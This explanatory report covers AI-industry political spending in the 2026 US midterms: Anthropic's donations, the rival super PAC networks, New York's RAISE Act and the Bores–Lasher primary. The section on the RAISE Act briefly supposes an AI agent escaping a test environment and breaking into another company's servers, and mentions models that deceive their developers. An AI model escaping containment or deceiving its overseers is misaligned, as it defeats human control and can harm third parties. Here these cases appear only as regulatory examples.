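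Demands for stricter rules also began to address loss of human control over AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called in June for compulsory testing by third-party auditors. According to Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million*, the tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control and dangerous abilities to automate research.

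Anthropic's framework is separate from Public First's platform. Carson told CNBC that if Washington produced a comprehensive federal approach, overriding state laws would be "a natural part of our constitutional order". That leaves more room for a deal than the network's adverts might suggest. Both networks favour some safeguards, including protections for children online.

### The term that bars election spending

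Anthropic's February announcement mentioned no limit on how Public First Action could use the money, and most reporters assumed it would pay for election adverts. Birnbaum's *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety* described a donation to a group backing congressional candidates, and Pigman called the recipient a competing super PAC. The assumption was natural because, on the day of Anthropic's announcement, Public First Action announced adverts supporting Senator Marsha Blackburn, who was running for governor of Tennessee, and Defending Our Values announced adverts for Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska.

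In April Anthropic told Transformer that it had barred the use of its gift "to influence federal elections", but only after Transformer asked whether the donation complied with the law that forbids government contractors to make political contributions. That law is an obvious legal reason for the restriction, although Anthropic's statement did not mention it. Under the broader wording of the July announcement, neither donation may be used to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office.

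Under that wording, Public First Action may not pass Anthropic's money to its super PACs or spend it on adverts that urge a vote. It may spend the money on polling, research, lobbying and adverts about policy. Policy adverts can come close to electioneering. Transformer describes one campaign by the nonprofit that praised Representative Josh Gottheimer, told viewers that New Jersey needed leaders like him and asked them to call him about AI safeguards. An advert like this does not necessarily count as political activity for tax purposes, because it does not tell anyone how to vote. It is not known whether Anthropic's money paid for the campaign. Leading the Future also backed Gottheimer.

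### Whether restricted money frees other money

A restricted gift can help an election effort without any of it reaching a candidate. In July 2026 Public First Action launched a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). Outsiders cannot tell whether the nonprofit would have run the project without Anthropic's money. If it would have, Anthropic's gift could pay for the project and leave $15 million from other donors for the super PACs. Otherwise, the gift freed no money for them.

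If the tax rules let a 501(c)(4) spend just under half its budget on elections, every two dollars from Anthropic also let Public First Action spend up to one more dollar of other people's money on elections. Suppose other donors gave the nonprofit $60 million. Without Anthropic's money, it could spend almost $30 million on elections. Anthropic's first $20 million, all of it spent on public education, would raise that limit to almost $40 million, and the July gift would raise it to almost $50 million.

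This matters only if the nonprofit was near the limit. It probably wasn't in June, when CNBC put the network's spending at $20 million. It may have been by November, because the $63 million the group says it spent on the midterms is more than half of the roughly $100 million it had claimed by late July. That does not imply a breach, because the limit does not apply to gifts directly to the super PACs, the nonprofit may have raised more in the autumn, and some of the $63 million may have paid for policy adverts. But Transformer wrote that the nonprofit might have to stay well below half.

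The timing of the transfers fits the idea that Anthropic's gift freed up other money. Before the gift, the nonprofit had sent its super PACs only $50,000. Within two weeks of the announcement, it sent another $5.5 million. But Texas and North Carolina held primaries on 3 March, so the super PACs would have needed money in February anyway.

Anthropic said in April that it gave exclusively to support public education on AI policy and the promotion of safe AI. Public First's spokesman did not tell Transformer what share of the group's contributions could go to elections. Anthropic's statement covers how its own money may be used, but not how its gift affects the use of other donors' money. Anthropic could fairly respond that any gift to a group that also does political work frees other money for that work, and that a company could avoid this completely only by not funding Public First Action.

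Transformer instead took the restriction as a sign that Public First might be a "paper tiger", because reports of Anthropic's backing had made it look better equipped for the midterms than it was. That prediction was wrong. By late June, safety-aligned super PACs had spent nearly $28 million, against $22 million on the other side, according to Transformer's later figures in Fortune (2026). Transformer also suggested, more plausibly, that the publicity around Anthropic's gift may have attracted donors whose money had no such restriction.

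### Personal gifts and the company's other money

News reports often describe all of this as "Anthropic's money". The company and its employees gave through several channels, with different rules.

| Channel | Whose money | Amount | Can it help candidates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donations to Public First Action, February and July 2026 | The company's | $40 million | No, under the terms of the gifts |
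| Gifts to Public First PAC, May and June 2026 | Amodei's and five employees' | $3.15 million | Yes, through super PAC adverts |
| Gifts to campaigns, up to 31 March 2026 | Employees' | More than $880,000 | Yes, up to $3,500 per candidate per election |
| AnthroPAC, from April 2026 | Employees' | Up to $5,000 a year each | Yes, within the caps for corporate PACs |
| Gifts to Democratic committees and turnout groups in California, autumn 2026 | The company's | $900,000 | Yes, through the party |

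Amodei gave $1 million to Public First PAC on 4 May, and five employees gave $2,154,900 in the same quarter, according to *앤트로픽 CEO, ‘AI 규제’ 슈퍼팩에 거액 기부* (장, 2026). Peter Lofgren gave $999,900, Shauna Kravec $500,000, Jan Leike $400,000, Nicholas Joseph $250,000 and Adam Jermyn $5,000. All five gave in roughly the two weeks before the New York primary. Leike and Lofgren were also listed as donors in April, so the staff total for the year may be higher.

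AnthroPAC, a corporate PAC, could not raise this much quickly. If 500 employees each gave it the maximum, it would collect $2.5 million in a year. Six people gave Public First PAC more than that in seven weeks.

Employees also gave directly to campaigns. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* counted 302 such gifts from Anthropic staff by the end of March, averaging more than $12,500 for each employee who gave. OpenAI's staff had made 162 gifts worth just over $300,000. Direct gifts are more useful than the totals suggest because the campaign controls the money and can spend it on staff or rallies, which a super PAC cannot do on its behalf. Anthropic told Transformer that its employees donate "as private citizens".

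That is legally true, but some personal gifts by senior people may also serve the company. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, gave only to Democrats between 2016 and 2022, in sums of $35 to $2,900. His wife, Michelle Valentine, began making maximum donations to Republicans in April 2026. Shultz (2026), in *Anthropic's Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand*, points out that Anthropic was then suing the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Brown was also one of the company's main contacts with the White House. The timing suggests the donations may have been linked to Anthropic's interests, but there could be other reasons for the change.

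The California gifts are harder to reconcile with Anthropic's public position. Days before the election, the company gave $900,000 of its own money, including $525,000 to the state Democratic Party, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Anthropic’s $900,000 California Democrats donation explained* (2026), which relies on a New York Post report of a state filing. A party spokeswoman said the money would "help us elect Democrats up and down the ballot". The gifts did not break Anthropic's promise about candidates, which covers only its donations to Public First Action. But the company was still putting some of its own money into elections, and in this case it gave to one party.

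Anthropic is also building influence without donating. In October it announced a programme to advise 2028 presidential candidates of both parties on AI policy (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort to advise candidates*).

### Donors without names

Public First Action puts accountability and transparency first in its list of AI policy issues but keeps its own donors secret, which Transformer called ironic. Anthropic is the only donor the public can name, and its money could not go to the super PACs or pay for their adverts. The $5.5 million that the nonprofit had passed to the super PACs by the end of March must therefore have come from other donors, none of whom it has named.

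Public First has a policy of not discussing its donors. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gave $500,000 to the network under his own name. He told Transformer that he gave to counteract the AI industry's political spending, and that using a nonprofit in this way "seems pretty standard". The practice is common, but that is a weak justification from a group that campaigns for disclosure. Some donors have a better reason to stay anonymous, such as an OpenAI or X employee who funds a campaign for rules that their employer may oppose. That reason does not apply to wealthy donors with no such employer, and nobody outside the network knows how much of the money comes from each group.

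Disclosure on the other side also has gaps. As a government contractor, Perplexity could not contribute directly, but its gift reached Leading the Future through a technically separate entity called Perplex AI.

### A company asking for rules that suit it

David Sacks, the White House's AI and crypto adviser at the time, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that a regulated company gets the rules to work in its favour. Stricter rules could favour Anthropic because an outside audit or a security programme takes a much larger share of a small developer's budget than of a large one's. A company that already tests its models heavily would also have less to change than a rival that does not.

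Anthropic answered in February that effective rules would bring more scrutiny of companies like itself. It also said that transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models. That exempts most start-ups, but a company about to cross the threshold would take on the costs of complying just as it became a serious competitor. Chip export controls, another of Anthropic's priorities, would hold back its Chinese rivals regardless of their safety practices.

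The capture theory does not easily explain the July demands, however. A government power to block deployment would most burden the companies with the most capable models, including Anthropic. A company mainly seeking commercial advantage would also have reason to want one mild national rule in place of many state laws, which is what Leading the Future's donors are paying for. Anthropic opposes that unless Congress enacts something stronger. It may expect to pass an independent evaluation more easily than its rivals, but nobody can test whether it would until a law defines the evaluation. A rule that suits Anthropic could still be a good rule, so the company's motives are a weak guide to whether Congress should adopt it.

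### One industry on both sides

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) objects to both networks. It estimates that AI companies (including Anthropic), executives and investors gave more than $180 million to industry-affiliated super PACs and nonprofits ahead of the midterms. The Center argues that when a small group of rich insiders pays for the debate over regulating its own industry, it drowns out everyone else, an objection that largely applies even though the insiders disagree with each other.

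Public First's supporters reply that the public is already on their side. Anthropic cited polling in which 69% of Americans thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, and Carson has said he needs less money than his rivals because of public opinion. The polls are evidence that Americans want more regulation in general, but not that voters would choose Anthropic's priorities. In a Gallup poll cited by the Center, 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area, an issue none of those four priorities covers.

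The supporters' stronger argument is that donors who wanted stricter AI rules in 2026 had to either spend or let the other side spend unopposed. Leading the Future had started spending before Public First bought any adverts, and without a rival it would have been by far the largest AI-focused group in the election. The Center would prefer to change the law through stricter disclosure, better enforcement of the coordination rules and eventually an end to unlimited spending, but none of that could have happened before November.

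### Guardrails Alliance

Guardrails Alliance, a separate super PAC, tried to oppose Leading the Future without relying on an AI company. Two Democratic organisers, Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix, launched it on 18 June 2026 with money from tech employees, labour unions and parents. It had about $5 million and hoped to raise $15 million during the election cycle (Constantin, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance*). As a super PAC, it must name its donors.

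Its funding partly answers the Campaign Legal Center's objection, since unions and parents are not part of the AI industry. Tech workers are, but many of them donated in opposition to their employers' leaders. Relying on these donors limited how much it could raise, and its target for the whole cycle was less than Public First Action said it had raised in ten days in June.

The two groups also campaign differently. Public First is bipartisan and spends nearly all its money supporting candidates. *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that Guardrails Alliance's first general-election adverts were attacks. The group planned to spend $1.2 million against three candidates backed by Leading the Future: Republicans Aaron Flint in Montana and Jay Feely in Arizona, and Representative Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat who faced a democratic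 socialist.

On the day Guardrails Alliance announced those adverts, Guardrails Action, apparently its sister group, sent candidates a letter warning of "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulation (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). Critics accuse Leading the Future of using the same kind of threat. The tactic costs Guardrails Alliance less than electing allies, but it depends on candidates believing that a group with a few million dollars can hurt them.

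Public First moved closer to this approach after the election. According to *Anthropic готовит политическую кампанию против Big Tech перед выборами в США* (2026), a memo from the network lists its aims for 2027. It wants to discredit and defeat political campaigns funded by the tech industry, support candidates who favour AI safety, and secure federal AI laws that leave states free to make their own rules. That is a firmer position than Carson's in July, when he accepted that a comprehensive federal law could override the states. The network plans to continue its campaign in the 2028 presidential race and in elections for governor, attorney general and state legislatures.

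## New York's 12th district: the contest over Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a Democrat, has represented part of Manhattan's Upper East Side in the New York State Assembly since 2023. He has a master's degree in computer science and once worked for Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to government agencies. In 2025 he and State Senator Andrew Gounardes took the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act through the legislature. That October he entered the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, the seat Jerry Nadler was giving up.

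Leading the Future spent heavily to keep Bores out of Congress, and Public First spent more to support him. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress as saying that, up to late June, this was the only race in the country that both sides had contested.

### The bill that passed and the law that Hochul accepted

The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, by 58–1 in the Senate and 119–22 in the Assembly according to Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B*. MultiState, which tracks state legislation, described it as primarily a transparency bill. It required developers of frontier models to write and publish a safety plan, take steps to follow it, and report any safety incident to the state attorney general within 72 hours. It also barred developers from releasing a model that they judged to create an unreasonable risk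 of "critical harm". IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, gives the threshold for that harm as 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.

Governor Kathy Hochul did not act on the bill until 19 December, less than two weeks before it would have lapsed. Technology companies had lobbied against it, and she had first proposed replacing nearly all of its text with a version modelled on California's law. Legislators resisted, and in an unusual compromise Hochul signed the original bill while the legislature agreed to amend it in the new year, before it took effect on 1 January 2027.

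The table compares the two texts. Its description of the bill as passed also uses summaries by two law firms, Hunton (*New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, 2025) and Willkie (2025).

| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Version agreed with Hochul |
|---|---|---|
| Who carries the main duties | Anyone who has trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing for such models | Developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million |
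| Scale of harm in view | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Release of a dangerous model | Barred if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No bar |
| What developers must report | Critical harm, or an incident that gives clear evidence of a higher risk of it | A set list of incidents, most of which involve harm that has already happened |
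| Deadline for reports | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if someone is in imminent danger |
| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |

Hochul's amendments kept the 72-hour reporting deadline, compared with 15 days in California, but narrowed the list of events that developers have to report. For example, if an AI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's servers without hurting anyone, the developer would probably have had to report it under the bill as passed, because it is evidence of a higher risk. Under the agreed text, the developer might not have to. Loss of control counts there only if it causes death or injury, and a separate item on models that deceive their developers excludes anything that happens during an evaluation.

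The agreed text drops the bar on release. The restriction was modest, since the developer itself judged the risk, but it was the only provision in the bill that could have kept a model off the market. The agreed text also does not require outside testing, although a large developer must explain how it uses any third-party evaluators.

Some terms became stricter. The casualty threshold fell by half, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by fees on developers, will oversee the law. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), a press release on behalf of Gounardes, describes the law as tougher than California's. Gounardes, as a sponsor, had good reason to claim a win, but the comparison is correct for the deadline, the new office and the level of detail required in safety plans.

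### The first target

Leading the Future named Bores as its first target in mid-November 2025 and pledged $10 million to defeat him. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), Bores said the donors were afraid because he had passed the country's strongest AI safety law. His explanation is probably mostly right, but in November the bill was not yet law, and Hochul was still negotiating over its contents. The network may have hoped to influence the negotiations in Albany as well as the primary, but the timing is the only evidence for this.

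The network kept spending against Bores even after it came to support Hochul's version, and at least three-quarters of the money went out after early March. By then, beating him could not change New York's law, but it could keep him out of Congress and warn other legislators of the political risk of writing a bill as tough as his.

WYSU reports that an early advert against Bores argued that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules and crush innovation. His supporters nonetheless often said that the adverts never mentioned AI regulation because voters favour it. Later adverts and mailers turned to his time at Palantir, whose work for US immigration authorities makes the association damaging in a Manhattan Democratic primary. His campaign complained that the mailers accused him of secretly working for the AI industry and used tech slang that most recipients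 had never heard. The network most likely changed its message because the argument against state laws did not persuade Democrats.

The Palantir attack was an odd choice for a network whose donors include Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. The public record does not support the conclusion, drawn by some of Bores's supporters, that Palantir was paying for the adverts. Lonsdale's gift went to the network's Republican arm, while its Democratic arm ran the campaign against Bores.

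Pro-safety groups did most of their spending on Bores after early March. By then they had spent $602,208 on him, compared with $1.95 million from Leading the Future, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*. Over the next 15 weeks the pro-safety groups spent nearly $19 million more, about three times what Leading the Future added in the same period.

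Bores's opponents attacked him over this money. At a debate, Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy and one of the four leading candidates, told Bores that he was in the middle of a "civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". Schlossberg and Micah Lasher, a member of the Assembly like Bores, also said that Bores would be a puppet of the cryptocurrency industry, because the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen was funding a group that supported him. Bores's allies replied that his opponents were trying to confuse voters. Still, it was harder for Bores to present himself as the candidate whom AI donors wanted to stop once a crypto billionaire and a network best known for Anthropic's backing were paying for most of the adverts supporting him.

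### Two polls, nine points apart

In early March, each network gave Transformer a poll that favored its side. Public First's poll had Bores leading with 20%, one point ahead of Lasher. Brad Carson said that Bores still led after nearly $2 million in attacks. Leading the Future's poll put Bores at 11%, well behind Schlossberg. The figures match polls by Public Policy Polling and Schoen Cooperman Research, taken within a few days of each other in late February.

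Sampling error is unlikely to explain the nine-point gap in Bores's share, because with samples of 608 and 300 people it could account for only about five points. The pollsters probably differed in whom they counted as likely voters or in how they asked the questions, and each network chose whether to release its result. A third poll from the same days, by GQR, also had Bores at 11%. It matches the poll that Transformer attributes to George Conway, a lawyer and former Republican who was running mainly on a promise to impeach President Trump. Conway had no obvious reason to understate Bores in particular, so 11% looks slightly better supported than 20%, though a Hart Research poll found 19% less than two weeks later.

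| Pollster and dates (2026) | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Conway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schoen Cooperman, 4–9 February | 9% | 8% | 23% | 16% |
| Schoen Cooperman, 22–25 February | 11% | 6% | 23% | 13% |
| Public Policy Polling, 26–27 February | 20% | 19% | 18% | 13% |
| GQR, 25 February–2 March | 11% | 11% | 25% | 16% |
| Hart Research, 9–13 March | 19% | 14% | 22% | 10% |
| Honan Strategy Group, 16–22 April | 19% | 28% | 20% | 9% |
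| Hart Research, 6–9 May | 21% | 20% | 17% | 10% |
| Tavern Research, 11–15 May | 20% | 16% | 17% | 9% |
| GQR, 12–14 May | 26% | 23% | 14% | 17% |
| Emerson College, 16–17 May | 20% | 22% | 11% | 10% |
| Final count, 23 June | 34.9% | 38.9% | 10.9% | 6.1% |

About a third of voters were undecided in most of these polls, including Emerson's, five weeks before the vote.

### The result

Lasher won with 41,940 of the 107,890 votes to Bores's 37,637. Election-night articles give both men slightly higher shares. For example, PoliticsNY's *Micah Lasher wins NY-12 Democratic primary to succeed longtime Rep. Jerry Nadler* (2026) gives 39.04% and 35.01%, with about 94% of ballot scanners reporting. The gap was about four points in either count. Schlossberg came a distant third, followed by Nina Schwalbe, a public health specialist, with 7.2%, and Conway.

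Bores lost to Lasher by 4,303 votes. He would have won if 2,152 of Lasher's voters, or 2% of everyone who voted, had chosen him instead. Almost anything that moved that many voters could have decided the race, so several explanations of the result can be true at once.

### Who spent the money

Published totals for AI money in the race range from $23 million to $29 million, and the amount credited to Public First ranges from $13 million to $19 million. The figures differ mostly because sources made different choices about whom to include.

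AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*, a summary of a news article that used FEC data, gives the most precise split, with $19.26 million spent for Bores and $8.15 million against him, or $27.41 million in total. It attributes all $19.26 million to committees linked to Anthropic, but $3.3 million of that came from Larsen's super PAC, You Can Push Back, which was not part of the Public First network. WYSU counted more than $23 million from the two rival networks alone. Subtracting Leading the Future's share leaves about $15 million for Public First, so about $1 million must have come from other groups that supported Bores.

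| Spender | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Public First network | For Bores | About $15 million |
| You Can Push Back (Chris Larsen) | For Bores | $3.3 million |
| Other groups | For Bores | About $1 million |
| Leading the Future network | Against Bores | $8.15 million |
| Super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg | For Lasher | $10 million |

NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* put Public First's spending at roughly $13 million, but that figure dates from the night of the vote and probably misses the last purchases. The $15 million figure fits, though only just, within the $16 million that Citation Needed counted for all spending by Jobs and Democracy PAC, Public First's Democratic arm, in the whole election cycle. WYSU's total for all AI and technology groups, more than $29 million, is at least $1.6 million above the other count. It appeared three weeks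 after the vote, so it may include late filings or a wider set of groups.

Senior people at both Anthropic and OpenAI had given personally to the rival networks, but neither company's own money bought these adverts. Headlines about a war between the two companies make this unclear.

Leading the Future spent $8.15 million, less than the $10 million it had pledged. Bores said on election night that his opponents had spent more than $10 million. He may have been repeating the pledged figure or counting issue adverts that do not appear in the federal totals.

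### Did the money beat him?

Leading the Future's adverts may have caused Bores's defeat, since they only needed to sway about 2,000 people. The network spent about $76 per vote cast in the primary, a very large sum for one message about one candidate. NOTUS counted the result as one of the network's first wins in a competitive race.

Groups that supported Bores outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one. If Bloomberg's $10 million for Lasher is counted as spending against Bores, the outside money against him comes to $18.15 million, slightly less than the money for him. Bores's supporters spent about $510 for each vote he received, while Lasher's main outside backer spent about $240 per vote.

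Money did little for other candidates either. Conway's campaign had spent $5.7 million by 3 June, far more than any of the Bores, Lasher and Schlossberg campaigns, but he finished fifth.

The comparison of totals has a weakness, because three dollars spent praising Bores may not offset one dollar spent attacking him, especially if voters suspected that the rich donors behind the praise also wanted something. The attackers' adverts also ran largely unopposed on air until March. If they were working then, Bores's support should have fallen in February, but two Schoen Cooperman polls that month put him at 9% and then 11%. A change that small could be chance, but the polls show no sign that the adverts hurt him.

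### Did the attacks make him?

Many people who followed the race concluded the opposite. Nguyen, in *AI tried to bury this politician*, argued in May that the attacks had introduced Bores to people who had never heard of him. After the vote, The Verge's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* (2026) called the contest a draw and said that his popularity had surged once the industry's super PAC attacked him. WYSU also thought that the many adverts had mainly raised his profile.

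Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that Bores had been in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. He said the backlash had lifted Bores to within a few thousand votes of a seat in Congress.

The published polls cannot confirm the first half of that claim because they begin in February 2026, almost three months after the network named its target. Only Schoen Cooperman's poll shows Bores in single digits, and the network was already spending by then. He may well have had less support in October, as newly declared candidates usually do.

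The attacks may have made Bores better known, but Lasher, whom the AI groups left alone, gained at least as much over the whole campaign. Bores rose from around 10% in some February polls to 35% in June. Lasher started below him, at 8% and then 6% in the Schoen Cooperman polls, and he ended at 39%. Comparing polls by the same firm gives a mixed picture. GQR had Bores up 15 points and Lasher up 12 between early March and mid-May, while Hart had Bores up two and Lasher up six between mid-March and early May. Both men gained as undecided voters made up their minds and Schlossberg lost support.

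A narrower version of the backfire argument holds up better. Without the attacks, Public First and Larsen would have had much less reason to put more than $18 million behind a state legislator in a crowded primary. Bores's own campaign had spent only $1.9 million by 3 June. On this account, the attacks helped Bores by bringing him donors, and some of his prominence came from $19 million of friendly adverts rather than from voters' anger at the hostile ones. The effect would then depend on a rival network with money to spend, so a legislator attacked in a race that Public First skipped could not count on it.

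Most of the people arguing that the spending backfired have a stake in that conclusion. Carson and Calvin both want legislators to believe they can survive taking on the industry. They may still be right, but the rise in the polls they cite fits other explanations equally well.

### Nadler's seat and Nadler's choice

Lasher had the advantages that usually win an open seat. Nadler, his former employer and a member of Congress since 1992, endorsed him on 9 February, according to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D), George Conway (D)* (2026). Hochul and Bloomberg also supported him, as did two candidates who had dropped out, Erik Bottcher and Liam Elkind. Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026) describes him as a longtime member of the city's Democratic establishment who pitched himself as the most experienced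 candidate. His experience was mostly as an aide and official, and he had entered the legislature two years after Bores.

Nadler's endorsement did not immediately change the race. Polls two weeks later put Lasher at between 6% and 19%, and one in late April put him at 28%. An endorsement probably helps most when voters start following the race and someone pays to publicize it. The $10 million from Bloomberg's side would have been many times the amount needed for that.

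Geography also helped Lasher. The 12th district joins Manhattan's West and East Sides, which have long had their own politicians. West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race* called it predictable that the contest came down to the Assembly members from each side. In 2022, redistricting forced the West Side's Nadler to run against Carolyn Maloney, the East Side's long-serving congresswoman, and Nadler won. Lasher inherited Nadler's base and carried the Upper West Side comfortably. Maloney endorsed Bores, who did best in younger areas such as Kips Bay and Hudson Yards.

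Geography does not fully explain the result, because Lasher also did surprisingly well on the Upper East Side, where Bores should have been strongest. Possible reasons include the Palantir adverts, Bloomberg's support, and a preference among older voters there for the candidate with familiar backers. Published vote counts don't show how much each of these mattered.

The effect of the crowded field is equally hard to establish. About 28,000 people voted for one of the six other named candidates, more than six times the winning margin, and New York congressional primaries have no runoff. Whether a smaller field would have helped either of the top two depends on those voters' second choices. Schlossberg's supporters had heard him attack Bores over his backers, and Conway's had presumably chosen him because of impeachment.

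Lasher's ordinary advantages explain his 39% better than anything the AI groups did, since almost none of their spending concerned him. It is unclear what share Bores would have won without AI money in the race. He would have escaped the attacks but lost most of the $19 million and much of the press coverage. Rogelberg reports that observers expected Lasher to win anyway, and prediction markets had favoured him heavily as early as March. A panel survey of the same voters in January and June could have shown the effect of each set of adverts. Separate polls of 300 to 900 people, with margins of error of four to six points, cannot measure a two-point effect in either direction.

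### Two sponsors of the same law

Lasher had also sponsored the RAISE Act, and he supports a moratorium on building data centres, which many in the industry would mind more than the act. In his victory speech he told the "two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from them on protecting children, jobs or the environment. Rogelberg writes that he then pledged to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores, whom he had beaten. During the campaign an interviewer asked Bores where he and Lasher disagreed on policy, and Bores could not name anything.

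The primary is very weak evidence of what Manhattan Democrats think of AI regulation, because almost 74% of voters chose one of two men who had sponsored the same AI safety law. NOTUS notes that many people had expected the race to be a test of those views. AI may not have been on many voters' minds anyway. In a survey of more than 6,000 people by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance, although it had grown in importance faster than any other. The survey was not limited to the district, but its results make it less likely that the RAISE Act decided the primary.

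The choice between Lasher and Bores probably matters little for House votes on the federal proposals. Both would likely oppose overriding state laws without strong federal rules to replace them, and both would probably support mandatory testing. The choice would matter more when members decide which bills to write and how much time to give them. Bores understood the technology, had already negotiated a state AI law and had made the subject central to his campaign. Lasher talked more about housing, affordability and opposing Trump. Kovacevich said that Public First had wanted to claim that it had elected a vocal champion of AI regulation, but could not do so.

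The technology researcher Molly White told WYSU that first-term members write few laws, and that she thought both networks cared more about the message the race would send to other candidates. That would explain why Leading the Future spent $8.15 million against Bores, the lead author of the RAISE Act, but ignored Lasher, a co-sponsor who was not known for the bill.

When Axios asked Josh Vlasto about Bores's defeat, he said Leading the Future would keep backing candidates who support a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails", and he did not claim credit for the result. Calvin took this as a sign that the network knew it had not caused the defeat. Vlasto may also have seen little to celebrate, because the seat had gone to another supporter of the law that made Bores a target.

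## Other primaries: safe seats, likely winners and adverts that left out AI

Outside Manhattan, the two networks seldom spent against each other. Each backed its own candidates, mostly in safe seats, and by the end of June nearly all of those candidates had won. The table covers three states that held primaries in March, with figures from The Texas Tribune, Axios, NBC News' *Ads funded by AI industry are flooding the 2026 election* and Guardrails Alliance's totals for Illinois. The Texas figures stop in mid-March at the latest, so the full sums for candidates who went on to a runoff are probably higher.

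| Seat | Candidate | Network | Spending | Primary result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina, 4th | Valerie Foushee (D) | Public First | $1.6 million | Won |
| North Carolina, swing seat | Laurie Buckhout (R) | Leading the Future | $500,000 | Won |
| Texas, 10th | Chris Gober (R) | Leading the Future | $747,000 | Won |
| Texas, 8th | Jessica Steinmann (R) | Leading the Future | $511,000 | Won |
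| Texas, 19th | Tom Sell (R) | Leading the Future | $579,000 | Won in runoff |
| Texas, 32nd | Jace Yarbrough (R) | Leading the Future | Almost $130,000 | Won after the runner-up withdrew |
| Texas, 35th | Carlos De La Cruz (R) | Public First | Almost $480,000 | Won in runoff |
| Texas, 9th | Alex Mealer (R) | Public First | $234,000 | Won |
| Texas, Dallas seat | Colin Allred (D) | Public First | Almost $150,000 | Won in runoff |
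| Illinois, 8th | Melissa Bean (D) | Leading the Future | $1.14 million | Won |
| Illinois, 2nd | Jesse Jackson Jr. (D) | Leading the Future | $1.43 million | Lost |

The Texas runoff results are inferred from CNBC's end-of-June tally, which shows only one loss among the candidates Leading the Future backed (Jackson) and one among those Public First backed (Alex Bores in New York).

### North Carolina

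Foushee, who represents the Research Triangle, faced Nida Allam, a Durham County commissioner who ran to her left. Public First spent money on the race in the last weeks of the campaign, and no other major AI group did. The local argument about AI concerned a proposed data centre. Allam wanted a moratorium on data centres, while Foushee said she did not personally support the project but trusted local officials to decide.

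Public First wants stricter AI rules, yet it spent $1.6 million to protect Foushee, who had a mild record on the issue, from Allam, a challenger who wanted to restrain at least one part of the industry. Foushee had helped to write the "innovation agenda" of the New Democrats, a business-friendly group in the House, and The American Prospect (2025) describes that agenda as opposed to broad regulation of the AI industry. The most likely reason for the spending is that Foushee would have a say in any federal bill, because she sat on a bipartisan House task force on AI and co-chaired the House Democrats' AI commission. Allam's main AI issue, data centres, is also a separate matter from the testing of frontier models.

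Allam attacked Foushee for accepting AI-linked help, and Justice Democrats, a progressive group, ran an advert making the same point. Foushee won anyway.

Buckhout beat a crowded Republican field. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) counted her among three winners in "red seats" who were almost certain to reach Congress. NBC News more accurately called her district a swing seat, and she lost in November.

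### Texas

Retirements and the congressional map Republicans drew in 2025 left Texas with many open seats. American Mission, Leading the Future's Republican arm, accounted for more than three-quarters of AI-related super PAC spending on the state's congressional races up to mid-March.

The case that American Mission influenced a result is strongest in the race of Gober, a lawyer seeking an open seat. It paid for nearly half of all the advertising that supported him. The other three candidates it backed had advantages that did not come from its spending. President Trump had endorsed Steinmann. Yarbrough became the nominee when the second-placed candidate left the runoff. Sell won 40% in the first round, more than double anyone else's share, before American Mission spent anything on him. It then spent $579,000 in the opening weeks of his runoff.

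The Texas candidates Public First backed did not all share its views on AI policy. Allred, a former Dallas congressman running against his successor, Julie Johnson, called for federal rules that leave state laws in place. He also campaigned with a chatbot, built on Anthropic's Claude, that spoke as his puppy, and Johnson accused it of spreading misinformation. De La Cruz supported export controls on chips and better security at AI labs, which also fits the network's aims. Mealer, however, wanted "clear, uniform regulations across the country" and offered to help turn Trump's AI framework into law. Because that framework urges Congress to override state laws that impose "undue burdens", her position on preemption was closer to Leading the Future's than to that of the network that paid for her adverts.

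Leading the Future's endorsements were similarly odd. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the group had endorsed three House Democrats, Val Hoyle, Rob Menendez and Ritchie Torres, who had all said that AI needs regulation.

### Illinois

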